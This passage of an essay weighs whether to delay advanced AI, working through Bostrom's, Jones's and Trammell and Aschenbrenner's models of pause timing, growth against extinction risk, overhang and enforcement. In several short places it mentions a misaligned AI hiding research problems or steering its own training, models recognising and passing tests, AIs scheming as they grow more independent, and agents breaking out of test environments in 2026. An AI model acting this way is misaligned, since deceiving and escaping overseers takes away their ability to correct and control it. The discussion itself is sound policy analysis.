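In a footnote, he sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the danger. Readers of Riley Harris's summary of the paper complained that this possibility is the main reason people expect the risk to fall. One defender replied that an aligned AI that fixes everything forever is a severely unproven idea. Carl Shulman, who works on AI and existential risk, gives reasons to believe something similar in a comment reproduced in *Duration of the time of perils*. He suggests that aligned AI could block threats from misaligned AI, and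 that the same AI could enforce arms treaties for billions of years. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* considers low confidence in this scenario reasonable, because it combines several controversial premises. Anyone who justified work on existential risk by this scenario alone would be relying on a probability below 1%.

Thorstad's challenge weakens the case for delay less than it weakens the case for treating existential risk as all-important. If superintelligence would not make humanity safe from other dangers, there is less to gain by surviving the transition, but there is also less reason to hurry towards it. Bostrom's formula shows this when it is applied to humanity instead of an individual. Suppose the background risk is 20% a century, or 0.22% a year, both before and after a successful launch. If life after the launch is no better than life now, launching is never worth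 any risk. If the transition risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, then however much better life becomes, it is better to wait until that risk is down to about 2%, which takes at least 21 years.

People alive today carry more weight if humanity's future is short. If humanity can expect only four more centuries, the 62 million deaths in a year of delay are no longer negligible.

### Would it be good?

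Binder's model treats every successful transition as equally valuable. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that an exclusive focus on existential risk makes sense only if likely futures are either extremely good or nearly worthless. One reason to expect such a split is that any surviving society might eventually converge on something close to the best possible form. Forethought finds this and two other reasons inadequate, and concludes that people should also care about which values, institutions and distributions of power become permanent this century.

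A delay could affect those as well. Suppose it raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80% to 85% but makes the average surviving future 10% worse, perhaps because the governments that enforce it never give up their new powers. The expected value falls from 0.80 to about 0.77 of the best case, so the delay does harm overall even though it reduces existential risk. A delay could also make surviving futures better, if countries used the time to agree on how to share control of AI. Shulman's AI police illustrate the problem, since a system that can enforce a treaty for billions of years could also keep a dictatorship in power for that long.

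Some failed transitions would still leave a future with value. Barnett thinks advanced AIs with complex goals of their own would probably have moral value, so a takeover might replace one set of descendants with another. Greenblatt replied that even on this view, some futures could be many orders of magnitude better than others. If a takeover preserved half of the value that humans would have created, the best wait in Binder's example with a background risk of 0.1% would still be 22 years, down from 29.

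Whether the future would be good or bad overall matters more than any of these considerations. If most future lives, including those of animals, would be bad, preserving the future is not a benefit.

### Do possible people have claims?

Barnett also objects to counting future generations so heavily. He says unborn people are merely potential because present choices determine whether they will exist, so he judges policies mainly by how they affect people alive now and in the near future.

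A footnote in *Astronomical Waste* gives a more precise version of the problem. Almost any decision with large effects on the future changes which sperm fertilises which egg, and so who is born. Most people born after a three-year delay would not have existed without it, so they could not object that it made them worse off. If humanity dies out, no one will exist afterwards to object to the extinction.

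The argument excuses too much, because it would also excuse a government that buried nuclear waste carelessly. That policy would change who is born, so the people it poisoned in 2300 could not say that a safer one would have been better for them. Most people would still think the government had wronged somebody or done something bad. A defender can consistently accept a duty not to harm whoever is born while denying any duty to ensure that anyone is. But on this view, the end of humanity is no loss beyond the deaths of the last generation.

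A commenter on Bostrom's 2026 paper argued that falling birth rates and rising emissions show how little people care about posterity. But couples who choose not to have children may still want other people to have them. Rising emissions are better evidence, although they also reflect how hard it is to get countries to act together.

Future people do not have to count for much to change the result. If only the living count, a one-year delay in which 0.78% of people die breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.78 percentage points. If the entire future matters ten times as much as everyone alive today, the delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by only about 0.07 points.

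Discounting also reduces the weight given to future generations. At 1% a year, the welfare of a million people living 1,500 years from now counts for less than a third of one person's today, according to *The discount rate is not zero*. In Binder's model, a discount rate works just like background risk, because each reduces the value of success by a fixed fraction for every year of waiting. With a 1% discount rate and a 0.1% background risk, the best wait is about seven years if the transition risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. If it falls by only 2% a year, launching at once is best at the same discount rate.

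## How much risk faster growth could justify

Advanced AI could also make people much richer, a benefit that has played little part in the calculations so far. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for the past 150 years, and some observers think AI could raise that to 10%, which would double incomes every seven years. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk such growth would justify. He finds that the answer depends mostly on how much people who are already well off gain from becoming richer.

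### When to switch AI off

In Jones's simplest model, a planner who cares equally about everyone decides how many years, T, to run a powerful AI. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year there is a chance δ that everyone dies. Survivors keep the level of consumption they have reached. Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, so people who start with consumption c₀ end up with c₀e^(gT) and survive with probability e^(−δT). If u(c) is the value, or utility, of a year of life at consumption c, and being dead has a utility of zero, the planner maximises

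e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Running the AI slightly longer raises consumption by a fraction g. This adds g × c × u′(c) to utility, where u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption. It also brings a chance δ of losing u(c) altogether. The planner should stop when the gain and the loss are equal, which happens when

u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/δ

The left side, which Jones calls v(c), is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. The usual estimates put a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, and consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6 today. If AI brings 10% growth at a yearly risk of 1%, g/δ is 10, and the planner should run the AI until people are rich enough for v to reach 10. If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is only 5. Today's v already exceeds that, so the planner should never switch the AI on.

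How long v takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on diminishing returns to consumption. Jones uses a utility function that is standard in economics:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + ln c if γ = 1

The curvature parameter γ measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much if γ is 1 (logarithmic utility) and a quarter as much if γ is 2. Jones chooses the constant ū so that v is 6 today.

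If today's consumption is 1 and γ is 2, v(c) equals ūc − 1. Since v is 6 today, ū must be 7, and v reaches 10 when consumption is 11/7, or 1.57. Consumption reaches that level in four and a half years at 10% growth. With logarithmic utility, v(c) is 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold.

| Curvature γ | Best time to run the AI | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk |
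|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

The results differ so much because utility has an upper limit when γ is above 1. When γ is 2, a year of life at today's consumption is worth 6, and no amount of wealth can make it worth more than 7. Logarithmic utility has no limit, so a planner using it would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and a large literature in economics assumes γ is above 1.

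The limit of 7 may still be too low, because growth brings new products as well as more of the old ones. A rich person today can buy medicines that nobody could have bought a thousand years ago, however rich they were. If AI led to inventions as valuable as those, ū would rise, and growth would justify more risk than it does in the table.

Poorer people would also accept more risk. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of only 2.5. They would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, compared with 1.7% for the average American. This assumes the growth reaches them.

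### Longer lives

In Jones's richer model, the planner either adopts AI permanently or never adopts it, which probably suits superintelligence better than a model with an off switch. The whole extinction risk comes at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The highest acceptable risk is the one at which adopting AI and refusing it are equally good.

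With γ at 2, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. A year of life is worth 7 − 1/c. The planner discounts the future at 1% a year, after allowing for births, and 1% of people die, so each year counts for 2% less than the one before. The 7 therefore adds up to 7/0.02 = 350 over all future years. The 1/c shrinks as consumption grows, so it adds up to only 1/(0.02 + g). This gives the following totals:

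- Without AI: 350 − 1/0.04 = 325
- With AI and 10% growth: 350 − 1/0.12 = 341.7
- With AI, 10% growth and half the death rate: 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458

For growth alone, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9% (1 − 325/341.7). If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the highest acceptable risk rises to 29% (1 − 325/458). Nearly all of the increase comes from the longer lives, since halving the death rate without faster growth would justify a risk of 26%.

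| Curvature γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives do not have diminishing returns in the way that extra consumption does, and the planner can weigh the years of life they add directly against the years lost to extinction. Bostrom's calculations for people alive now favour early dates for the same reason. The case for accepting a large risk for progress therefore depends mostly on medical gains. Somebody who doubts that AI will slow ageing should accept a risk of only a few per cent, unless they also think γ is close to 1.

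Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk in Jones's results. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate falls, because the planner is risking an enormous future for a limited gain. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90% at the lowest discount rate Jones tries. That figure depends on a constant birth rate, under which fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example, where the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long, Jones gets a limit of 50%.

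Even 50% is far from Bostrom's conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* that avoiding one percentage point of risk is worth millions of years of delay, mainly because Jones compares AI now with no AI ever. If humanity could have the longer lives a century later at a much lower risk, a planner who cared about all future generations would wait.

### Adding a pause

Jones acknowledges this omission. He says it may be best to delay AI until the risk can fall no further, and that calculations like his apply from then on. Tom Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds a pause to the simplest model and lets the economy grow by 2% a year while the AI is off. That growth alone cuts how long it is best to run the AI from 37 years to 15, because people can now get richer without it. These figures assume almost logarithmic utility, and an AI that brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly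 risk.

Houlden then supposes that AI brings 30% growth at a yearly risk of 1%, and that a six-month pause for safety research lowers this risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. In his results, the pause is worthwhile only if curvature is weak and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. At best, the pause adds about 3% to the discounted value of the future. If the planner can choose the length of the pause, and each year of it lowers the yearly risk by 10%, the best pause with weak curvature is 5 or 13 years, depending on the discount rate. With stronger curvature, he finds it best not to pause.

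That last finding is unreliable. In August 2025, Houlden added a note saying that an error in the code that calculated the best pause length had made it return a local optimum instead of the best length overall. His corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the original missed. He had already warned readers not to take the numbers too literally.

The value of reducing the yearly risk also depends on when the planner switches the AI off. With γ at 2, 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk, a planner following Jones's rule switches it off after about five years, so a slightly lower yearly risk brings little benefit. With logarithmic utility, the AI runs for 80 years, and the same reduction is worth much more.

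If launching AI is a single irreversible gamble instead, a delay of a few years has to lower the risk only slightly to be worthwhile. Theеse examples assume that a launch today would carry a 20% risk, and they use the numbers from Jones's richer model, with 2% growth during the wait. If γ is 2 and AI halves the death rate, a three-year delay breaks even when it lowers the risk to 19.2%. With logarithmic utility, 10% growth and no change in death rates, it must lower the risk to 18.9%. Safety progress of 2% a year would be enough in both cases. If γ is 2 and AI brings only growth, the delay needs no safety progress at all, because a 20% risk is four times the risk that the growth would justify.

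People who disagree strongly about the value of growth can therefore agree on a short delay, as long as they expect some safety progress. The exception is someone who believes both that utility has no upper limit and that AI would make consumption practically infinite, because each year of delay would then give up an enormous amount of utility.

### Paying for safety

Houlden points out that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless people invest in safety research during it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates how much they should invest. He takes the arrival of AI as given and uses the $10 million value that American policymakers place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head. For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during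 the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

In his model, people choose how much to spend, x, before a one-off extinction risk arrives. The risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, and α is how effective the spending is. Jones's baseline is a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. Half of it is removable, and spending one whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. The total comes to 1.58 years of GDP, which removes two thirds of the removable risk and leaves 0.67%. This gives no weight to future generations. If people also care about one future population the size of today's, the best share rises to 29.5%.

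Since these inputs are guesses, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In the other third it was nearly always zero, usually because the risk was very small or spending could do little to reduce it.

The effectiveness of spending is the least certain of the guesses, because nobody knows how much risk reduction a year's GDP would buy. The baseline share would come to more than $4 trillion a year in the United States alone, far more than today's safety researchers could use. But the argument for spending heavily also supports some delay, since delay also gives up income for safety. If AI would raise growth from 2% to 10%, a one-year delay would leave people about 8% poorer in every later year than they would have been without it. Someone who would give up 8%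 of GDP to reduce the risk has little reason to refuse a delay that is about as effective and costs about the same.

### Getting through the danger faster

In Jones's models, people who refuse AI face no other extinction risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential risk and growth* (2020) instead starts from a world that already has dangerous technologies, where slower growth can prolong the danger. A new version of the paper by Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) describes the mechanism more generally.

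Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology, A, and write the risk at that level as δ(A). The faster technology advances, the less time humanity spends at each level, so the total risk is

∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

If humanity must pass through a stage with a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, the total risk is 18% if the stage lasts 20 years and less than 10% if it lasts ten. If progress stopped during that stage, catastrophe would eventually be certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower for a while, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

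Speeding up helps only if the later stages are safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect this because they think richer societies will sacrifice more for safety. In their model, the level of technology, A, sets the highest possible consumption. Society consumes a share x of that and gives up the rest for safety. The yearly risk is proportional to A^α × x^β, with β greater than α. If α = 1 and β = 2, doubling A doubles the risk when x stays the same. If people instead halve x, they consume as much as before and the risk falls to half its original level.

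Whether they do so depends on how quickly the benefits of extra consumption diminish. The less a rich society gains from consuming more, the more willingly it pays for safety, so if those benefits diminish quickly enough, the yearly risk rises at first and later falls. Quickly diminishing benefits are therefore a reason to refuse a gamble on growth in Jones's model, but a reason to expect growth to bring safety in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's. They also give an economic answer to Thorstad's complaint that people who expect the danger to pass rarely say why. But Aschenbrenner also found that a catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish rapidly.

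The argument also depends on governments responding reasonably well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can increase risk if policy fails badly enough. Assuming a single planner is optimistic for AI, where competing companies set the pace. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the danger depends on market structure and institutions as well as the technology.

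Everything that affects risk also has to speed up together. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, protective policies improve only as time passes, however fast technology advances. Faster technological progress then outpaces them, and the chance of survival can drop to zero. This example fits AI well if legislators and auditors cannot work much faster than they do now.

For AI, though, the most doubtful assumption is that risk depends on the level of technology and not on how quickly people develop it. This holds if each dangerous experiment carries the same risk whenever it is done, but if haste makes experiments more dangerous, faster development raises the total risk. For example, if doubling the pace quadruples the yearly risk, humanity faces four times the yearly risk for half as long, and the total roughly doubles. Lifland estimates a lower risk for his plans with a longer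 takeoff, which fits this pattern, although the plans also differ in other ways.

The latest version of the paper (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) allows for both effects and concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, interprets the paper as showing that time itself becomes dangerous as soon as there is any risk at all. But according to a passage it quotes from the paper, faster growth increases the risk from new experiments if that risk rises more than proportionally with their pace.

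Delaying advanced AI is also a much narrower step than slowing the whole economy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. Governments could likewise hold back only superintelligence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest against a delay that keeps the world at a dangerous level of AI, and much weaker against one that comes before anyone has built dangerous systems.

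## Where in the process the extra years fall

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument supports an early delay, but Bostrom and the AI Futures Project would rather use most of the extra time later, when researchers have very capable systems to study.

Suppose companies would otherwise reach the automated coder at the start of 2029, and AI that beats the top human experts 18 months later. Governments decide to add three years. They can delay the automated coder and let everything after it proceed at its original speed, or let the automated coder arrive on time and slow down what follows.

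| | Automated coder | AI that beats top experts | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | Start of 2029 | Mid-2030 | 1.5 years |
| Later start | Start of 2032 | Mid-2033 | 1.5 years |
| Slower takeoff | Start of 2029 | Mid-2033 | 4.5 years |

Both delays end in mid-2033. A later start gives researchers and regulators the same 18 months with automated coders that they would have had without a delay. A slower takeoff gives them four and a half years, but it gives anyone who steals or misuses the systems just as long. People also lose less from a slower takeoff than from a later start, because companies can start using automated coders in 2029 instead of 2032.

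### Bostrom's phases

Bostrom's basic model has safety improving at a constant rate, but his multiphase model lets the rate change. Phase 1 lasts until somebody could deploy full AGI, which in the example happens some time after the automated coder. Researchers can study weaker systems during this phase, but they don't know which algorithms the final system will use. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause after the system is finished. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at the start, because researchers can then test the real system under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. Progress slows again once they have solved the easier problems.

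| Phase | Length | Share of the risk removed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1: before AGI | 0 to 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| 2a: windfall | 3.6 months | 70% |
| 2b: fast progress | 1 year | 25% |
| 2c: slower progress | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| 2d: very slow progress | No limit | 2% |

If the starting risk is 50% and the rate for phases 1 and 2c is 5%, three extra years before AGI lower the risk to 43%, while three years after AGI lower it to 24%. Most of the reduction after AGI comes in the first 1.3 years, which bring the risk down to 26%. The 3.6-month windfall period removes as much risk as seven years of work before AGI would.

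But this gain comes only once. If developers were going to pause for 1.3 years anyway, adding three years before AGI would lower the risk as much as adding them after the pause, because progress is 5% a year in both periods.

Bostrom then calculates the best length for the pause, using his middle values for discounting and risk aversion and assuming that life becomes twice as good after a successful launch. The results below assume 5% progress in the slow phases, and the percentages are the risk of launching AGI today.

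| Time until AGI exists | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | None | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

The same few answers recur because Bostrom assumes that progress slows at 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years. His results imply that a pause is worth continuing during the windfall while the risk is above about 2.5%. This threshold rises to about 10% in phase 2b and about 31% in phase 2c, so it often rises above the current risk when a phase ends. The best pause therefore depends mainly on the phase lengths he chose. He gives sensible reasons for the order of the phases but no measurements of how long they last. With AGI already available and an initial risk of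 50%, the best pause would be 3.3 years instead of 1.3 if phase 2b lasted three years instead of one.

Bostrom again uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, which is too high for short waits, but the rate matters less here than in the basic model. If AGI already exists and the risk is 20%, the best pause stays at 1.3 years even if the death rate falls to 0.07% when the pause begins. If the risk is 50%, the same fall lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years. The real death rate is between 0.07% and 2.5%, so the best pause at a 50% risk is probably between those two lengths. If the new systems instead made the world dangerous enough to double the death rate to 5%, the best pause at a 20% risk would shrink to 6.6 months.

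A late pause also provides information that nobody can get earlier. In another version of the model, the risk when AGI arrives is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, with an average of 50%. Developers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The first test comes after about ten weeks, when the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. This assumes that a dangerous system has not learned to recognise tests and pass them.

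### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom also lets the decision-maker shorten phase 1. Suppose AGI would normally take ten years and the risk is 50%. The best plan in the model is then to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch it 8.7 years ahead of schedule. At an 80% risk, the best launch is still 2.8 years early. Results like these motivate his motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks leaders may have more control over the pause than over the date of AGI, which depends on technical difficulty and how much competing companies invest.

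Arriving sooner is so attractive in the model partly because the windfall is the same size however fast developers get there, so skipping a year of phase 1 loses only that year's 5%. In practice, the windfall probably depends on work done beforehand. Researchers who arrive with tested auditing methods, secure computers and trained staff will learn much more in the first 3.6 months than researchers who first have to put these in place.

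The model also assumes that AGI is harmless until somebody launches it. In practice, companies use their best systems internally, where a misaligned one could already do damage. With a starting risk of 50%, the first 1.3 years of the pause still improve humanity's chances unless merely keeping the system carries more than a 26% chance of catastrophe per year. The next 1.7 years, which would complete a three-year pause, help only if that yearly chance is below 1.7%. These figures leave ordinary deaths aside. A short pause late in the process is therefore easy to justify even if the system is fairly dangerous, but a long one requires very good control of it.

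### Pacing hardest late in takeoff

The AI Futures Project also wants most of the slowdown to happen late, but it treats takeoff itself as dangerous. Its rule would reserve at least 70% of computing power for serving customers and 25% for safety research, which would slow companies mostly while AI was still fairly weak.

Its proposal that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research would shift the extra time later in the process. When progress is slow, a nine-month-old model is almost as good as the newest one. When the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, the newest model can do tasks nearly five times as long, so the rule restrains companies most when progress is fastest. The rule would also delay when AI could sabotage research or align its successor with itself instead of with humans. The public would probably get each new model before the company's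 researchers could use it to build the next one.

Starting the slowdown earlier would mainly lengthen the period before the automated coder, with less effect on the length of takeoff. The AI Futures Project says this could be good or bad, depending on which capability levels carry most of the risk. An early start also gives regulators practice and, if companies cannot yet protect their models from theft, leaves competitors less to steal because AI spends longer at lower capability levels.

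The group is confident that aggressive pacing would be good from roughly the arrival of the automated coder onwards. Its members disagree about starting now, partly because their forecasts differ. Someone who expects the automated coder in 2027 thinks the late stage is already close, while someone who expects it in 2030 thinks starting now would put most of the delay before takeoff. Of the trials they recommend in the meantime, they think a rule requiring companies to use 5% to 20% of their computing power for safety would do the most direct good.

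### The schedule of Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* is the AI Futures Project's scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. It combines a later start with a slower takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan who is not a listed author, describes the schedule. The United States and China agree in the late 2020s to regulate AI together. From the early 2030s, companies train better models under a capability ceiling, which both governments raise at the same time and by the same amount. Everyone in the world can use the resulting models.

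In the mid-2030s, the governments stop raising the ceiling, with AI at about the level of the top human experts. Billions of copies then work on alignment and on most of humanity's other problems. Astral Codex Ten says this pause would last about ten years, though its own dates leave only about five. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons, while human governments continue to make policy. Superintelligence follows soon after.

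That last date is partly a storytelling choice. Astral Codex Ten says that if the AIs thought they needed until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence was safe, people should give them that time, because waiting would be much safer with aligned AIs in charge of the most dangerous decisions.

Without the agreement, AI would pass the level of the top human experts by 2030. Under the plan, it reaches that level in the mid-2030s and stays there for about five years. So roughly half of the ten-year delay comes before AI reaches that level, and half comes while it stays there.

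Life would still change quickly during the delay. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the economy in the scenario is growing by about 85% a year by 2032 or 2033. At the long stop, the number of AI workers doubles once or twice a year. One hope expressed on Astral Codex Ten is a cure for cancer by 2035. If the plan delivered anything like this, people would lose far less by waiting for superintelligence than they do in Bostrom's calculations, where the main benefits come only after the launch.

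Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would bring quick medical gains, but his doubts apply only partly here because the AIs in Plan A are more capable than the ones he has in mind. He also thinks a sudden change in the death rate at that stage would more likely be an increase, for instance if such systems helped set off a major war. If AI reaches the level of top experts only in the mid-2030s, there would be very little time for the clinical trials needed to have a cure for cancer by 2035.

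The main reason the plan doesn't make the stop longer is that the agreement might collapse. Another reason is that chips and algorithms would keep improving, until a small laboratory could train a dangerous system.

### Overhang

An overhang builds up when a rule stops developers from training more capable models but lets them gather what they would need to do it. Companies would still buy chips to serve their customers. Even under the AI Futures Project's simplest proposal, in which companies use all their computing power to serve existing models, human researchers could keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. Companies could also generate training data before the pause and save it.

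Suppose, for illustration, that the number of chips doubles every year and that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every year. A three-year pause that stops only large training runs would leave developers with 64 times as much effective computing power as they had at the start. If the pause also froze algorithms, they would have eight times as much. If it froze the supply of chips as well, they would have no more than they started with.

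An overhang can offset part of a delayed start. Eight times as many chips could run eight times as many copies of the automated coder. If each doubling of the copies made research 20% faster, takeoff would shrink from 18 months to about 10. AI that beats the top experts would then arrive only about two years and four months late instead of three years, and people would have less time to deal with the most dangerous stage than without a delay.

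A slower takeoff can create an overhang too. Chips would pile up while AI stayed at the level of top experts, and if the agreement collapsed, companies could use all of those chips to race to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project calls this unused computing power "dry tinder" and has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", which would destroy the chips so that companies couldn't use them to race.

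There is little direct evidence about how large an overhang would be, because the pauses so far have lasted only weeks. People disagree most about algorithms. In the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one commenter expected researchers to find an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware could run superhuman AI, and wanted governments to restrict the sharing of new ideas. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. If so, limiting computing power would also slow algorithmic progress, and most of the overhang would consist of chips. Neither commenter offered data to support these claims.

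The answer affects which input governments should restrict. Plan A lets computing power grow and tries to hold back algorithmic progress. One critic proposed a "Plan A*" that would restrict the supply of chips, which would also slow algorithmic progress. He thought this would often gain 15 to 30 years by itself. Another participant in the discussion noted that an unexpected breakthrough would have a much greater effect under Plan A, because many more chips would already be available to use it. But a longer delay also gives algorithms more time to improve. In an extreme case Bostrom mentions, people could eventually run superintelligence on ordinary consumer hardware, and nobody could enforce a pause.

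Overhang is a stronger objection to a complete freeze than to a moving ceiling. If regulators raised the ceiling slowly after a pause, they could stop companies from using at once everything they had accumulated, and the world would have time to get used to each level of AI. But if the rules collapsed, nothing would stop companies from using the whole overhang.

### Would the late pause happen?

Someone has to recognise when to begin a late pause. The definition of the automated coder depends on what companies would rather give up, so no benchmark can show exactly when AI has reached that milestone. Companies might also make their models underperform on tests of AI research to avoid tighter limits. In the example, six months of argument over whether AI had reached the milestone would use up a third of an ordinary takeoff. Bostrom's version has a similar problem, since he accepts that superintelligence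 may arrive through many small deployments instead of a single launch.

Developers would then have to stop just when continuing looked most profitable. Bostrom hopes leaders may by then focus more on making sound decisions about deployment. That is possible, but the competition that makes the date of AGI hard to change would not disappear once AGI existed. He also says that safety tests have little value unless decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

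Whether to wait for a later pause depends on how likely it is to happen and how much more it would reduce the risk. With the same 50% risk and 5% rate as before, a three-year delay before AGI lowers the risk to 43%. A three-year delay after AGI lowers it to 24%, but if that delay is promised and never happens, the risk stays at 50%. If governments can be sure of the early delay, the late one is better only if it has more than about a 27% chance of happening. If progress in the slow phases is 10% a year, the late delay needs a 48% chance.

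Even if developers stop in time, the windfall depends on the system helping researchers, or at least not hindering them. A misaligned system might recommend training methods that leave its own aims unchanged, or hide problems in the research it does for them. If this kept progress at 5% a year, three years of work after AGI would lower the risk only to 43%, the same as three years before it, and developers would have spent those years with a dangerous system already built.

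Plan A stops at the level of top human experts partly for this reason. According to Astral Codex Ten, AIs will probably become gradually less aligned as they act more independently and get better at scheming, but at that level they may not yet be working against humans in everything they do. The first task would be to make them trustworthy enough to do honest alignment research. This may be achievable, but OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, when AI was still well below Plan A's stopping point.

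These doubts favour splitting the delay. With Bostrom's 5% rate, governments could place 1.7 of the three years before AGI and keep 1.3 for afterwards, and the risk would still fall to 24%. If the late pause never happened, the risk would be 46% instead of 50%. Splitting the years would be a mistake if the early part made the late part less likely. Bostrom worries that people would decide an early pause had been pointless and refuse another when it mattered. The AI Futures Project instead expects early pacing to set a precedent and make later pacing easier. A small early trial would test this with little downside, and if it failed, the failure would be a weaker argument against the next attempt.

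## How a delay is brought about, and what rivals do meanwhile

Somebody has to make companies wait, whether the extra years come early or late. Bostrom describes three ways to do it. A leading company can stop while it is ahead, a government can restrain its own companies, or several governments can agree to restrain theirs. Restraining more competitors can delay AI for longer but requires more enforcement. The first row of the table is Bostrom's estimate, and the other two come from the AI Futures Project.

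| Route | Time it can buy | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A leading company stops | A few months | A competitor catches up |
| The United States restrains its companies | About a year | China catches up |
| The United States and China agree | Years, perhaps decades | The agreement collapses or somebody gets round it |

Bostrom finds the first route relatively attractive. It needs no regulator, and it can hardly become permanent, because it ends when a competitor draws level. If the case for caution is strong enough by then, the competitor might stop too. But a company in a close race has almost no lead to use up, and haste is most dangerous in a close race. Bostrom thinks it is currently unclear which company is ahead.

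These limits matter for the delays that earlier calculations favoured. A four-month lead would be long enough for the 3.6-month "safety windfall" in Bostrom's model of a late pause, but not for the year of fast progress that follows. A national slowdown would cover most of that year. A three-year pause after AGI exists would need an agreement, unless Chinese companies chose to stop too.

### How long the American lead would last

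The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States. If American companies stopped altogether, the group thinks China would take about a year to catch up, because much of its progress comes from using American algorithms and from distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one).

A lag of four to eight months is large by the usual measures of progress. At the recent growth rate of METR's time horizon, it means the best American models can do tasks two to four times as long as the best Chinese models can. On Epoch's index, it equals about five to nine points, up to half the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. These figures are conversions of the estimated lag, so they do not confirm it. The lead may also be larger when unreleased models are counted, since Anthropic's fastest recent gains were in models it had not released.

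If China is steadily six months behind American companies and would need twelve months to reach their current level with nothing to copy, it would advance at about half its present speed during that time. American companies could then slow to half speed and stay ahead as long as they kept their work secret. But their security is far from good enough for that, and China might speed up once its own AI could do more of the research. The AI Futures Project's limit of a year or so is therefore safer to plan with.

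The AI Futures Project has several replies to the objection that a national slowdown would let China win. China might slow down too, because it also wants AI to be safe. If it doesn't, the United States can speed up again before it loses its lead, and the experience of slowing down would still help if the two countries later reached an agreement. The weak point is that speeding up again could take time. If the United States had a one-year lead, the government took three months to notice that China was close, and companies took another three to return to full speed, the slowdown could use only half of that lead.

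The United States also tries to protect its lead by restricting chip exports. On 16 November it tightened the rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a licence to ship these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Such rules could lengthen a national slowdown by keeping China further behind, but they also give China a reason to distrust an agreement.

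### The pauses of 2026

Companies have already stopped some of their work several times, mostly because their AI systems had broken out of tests.

| Company and date | What it stopped | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
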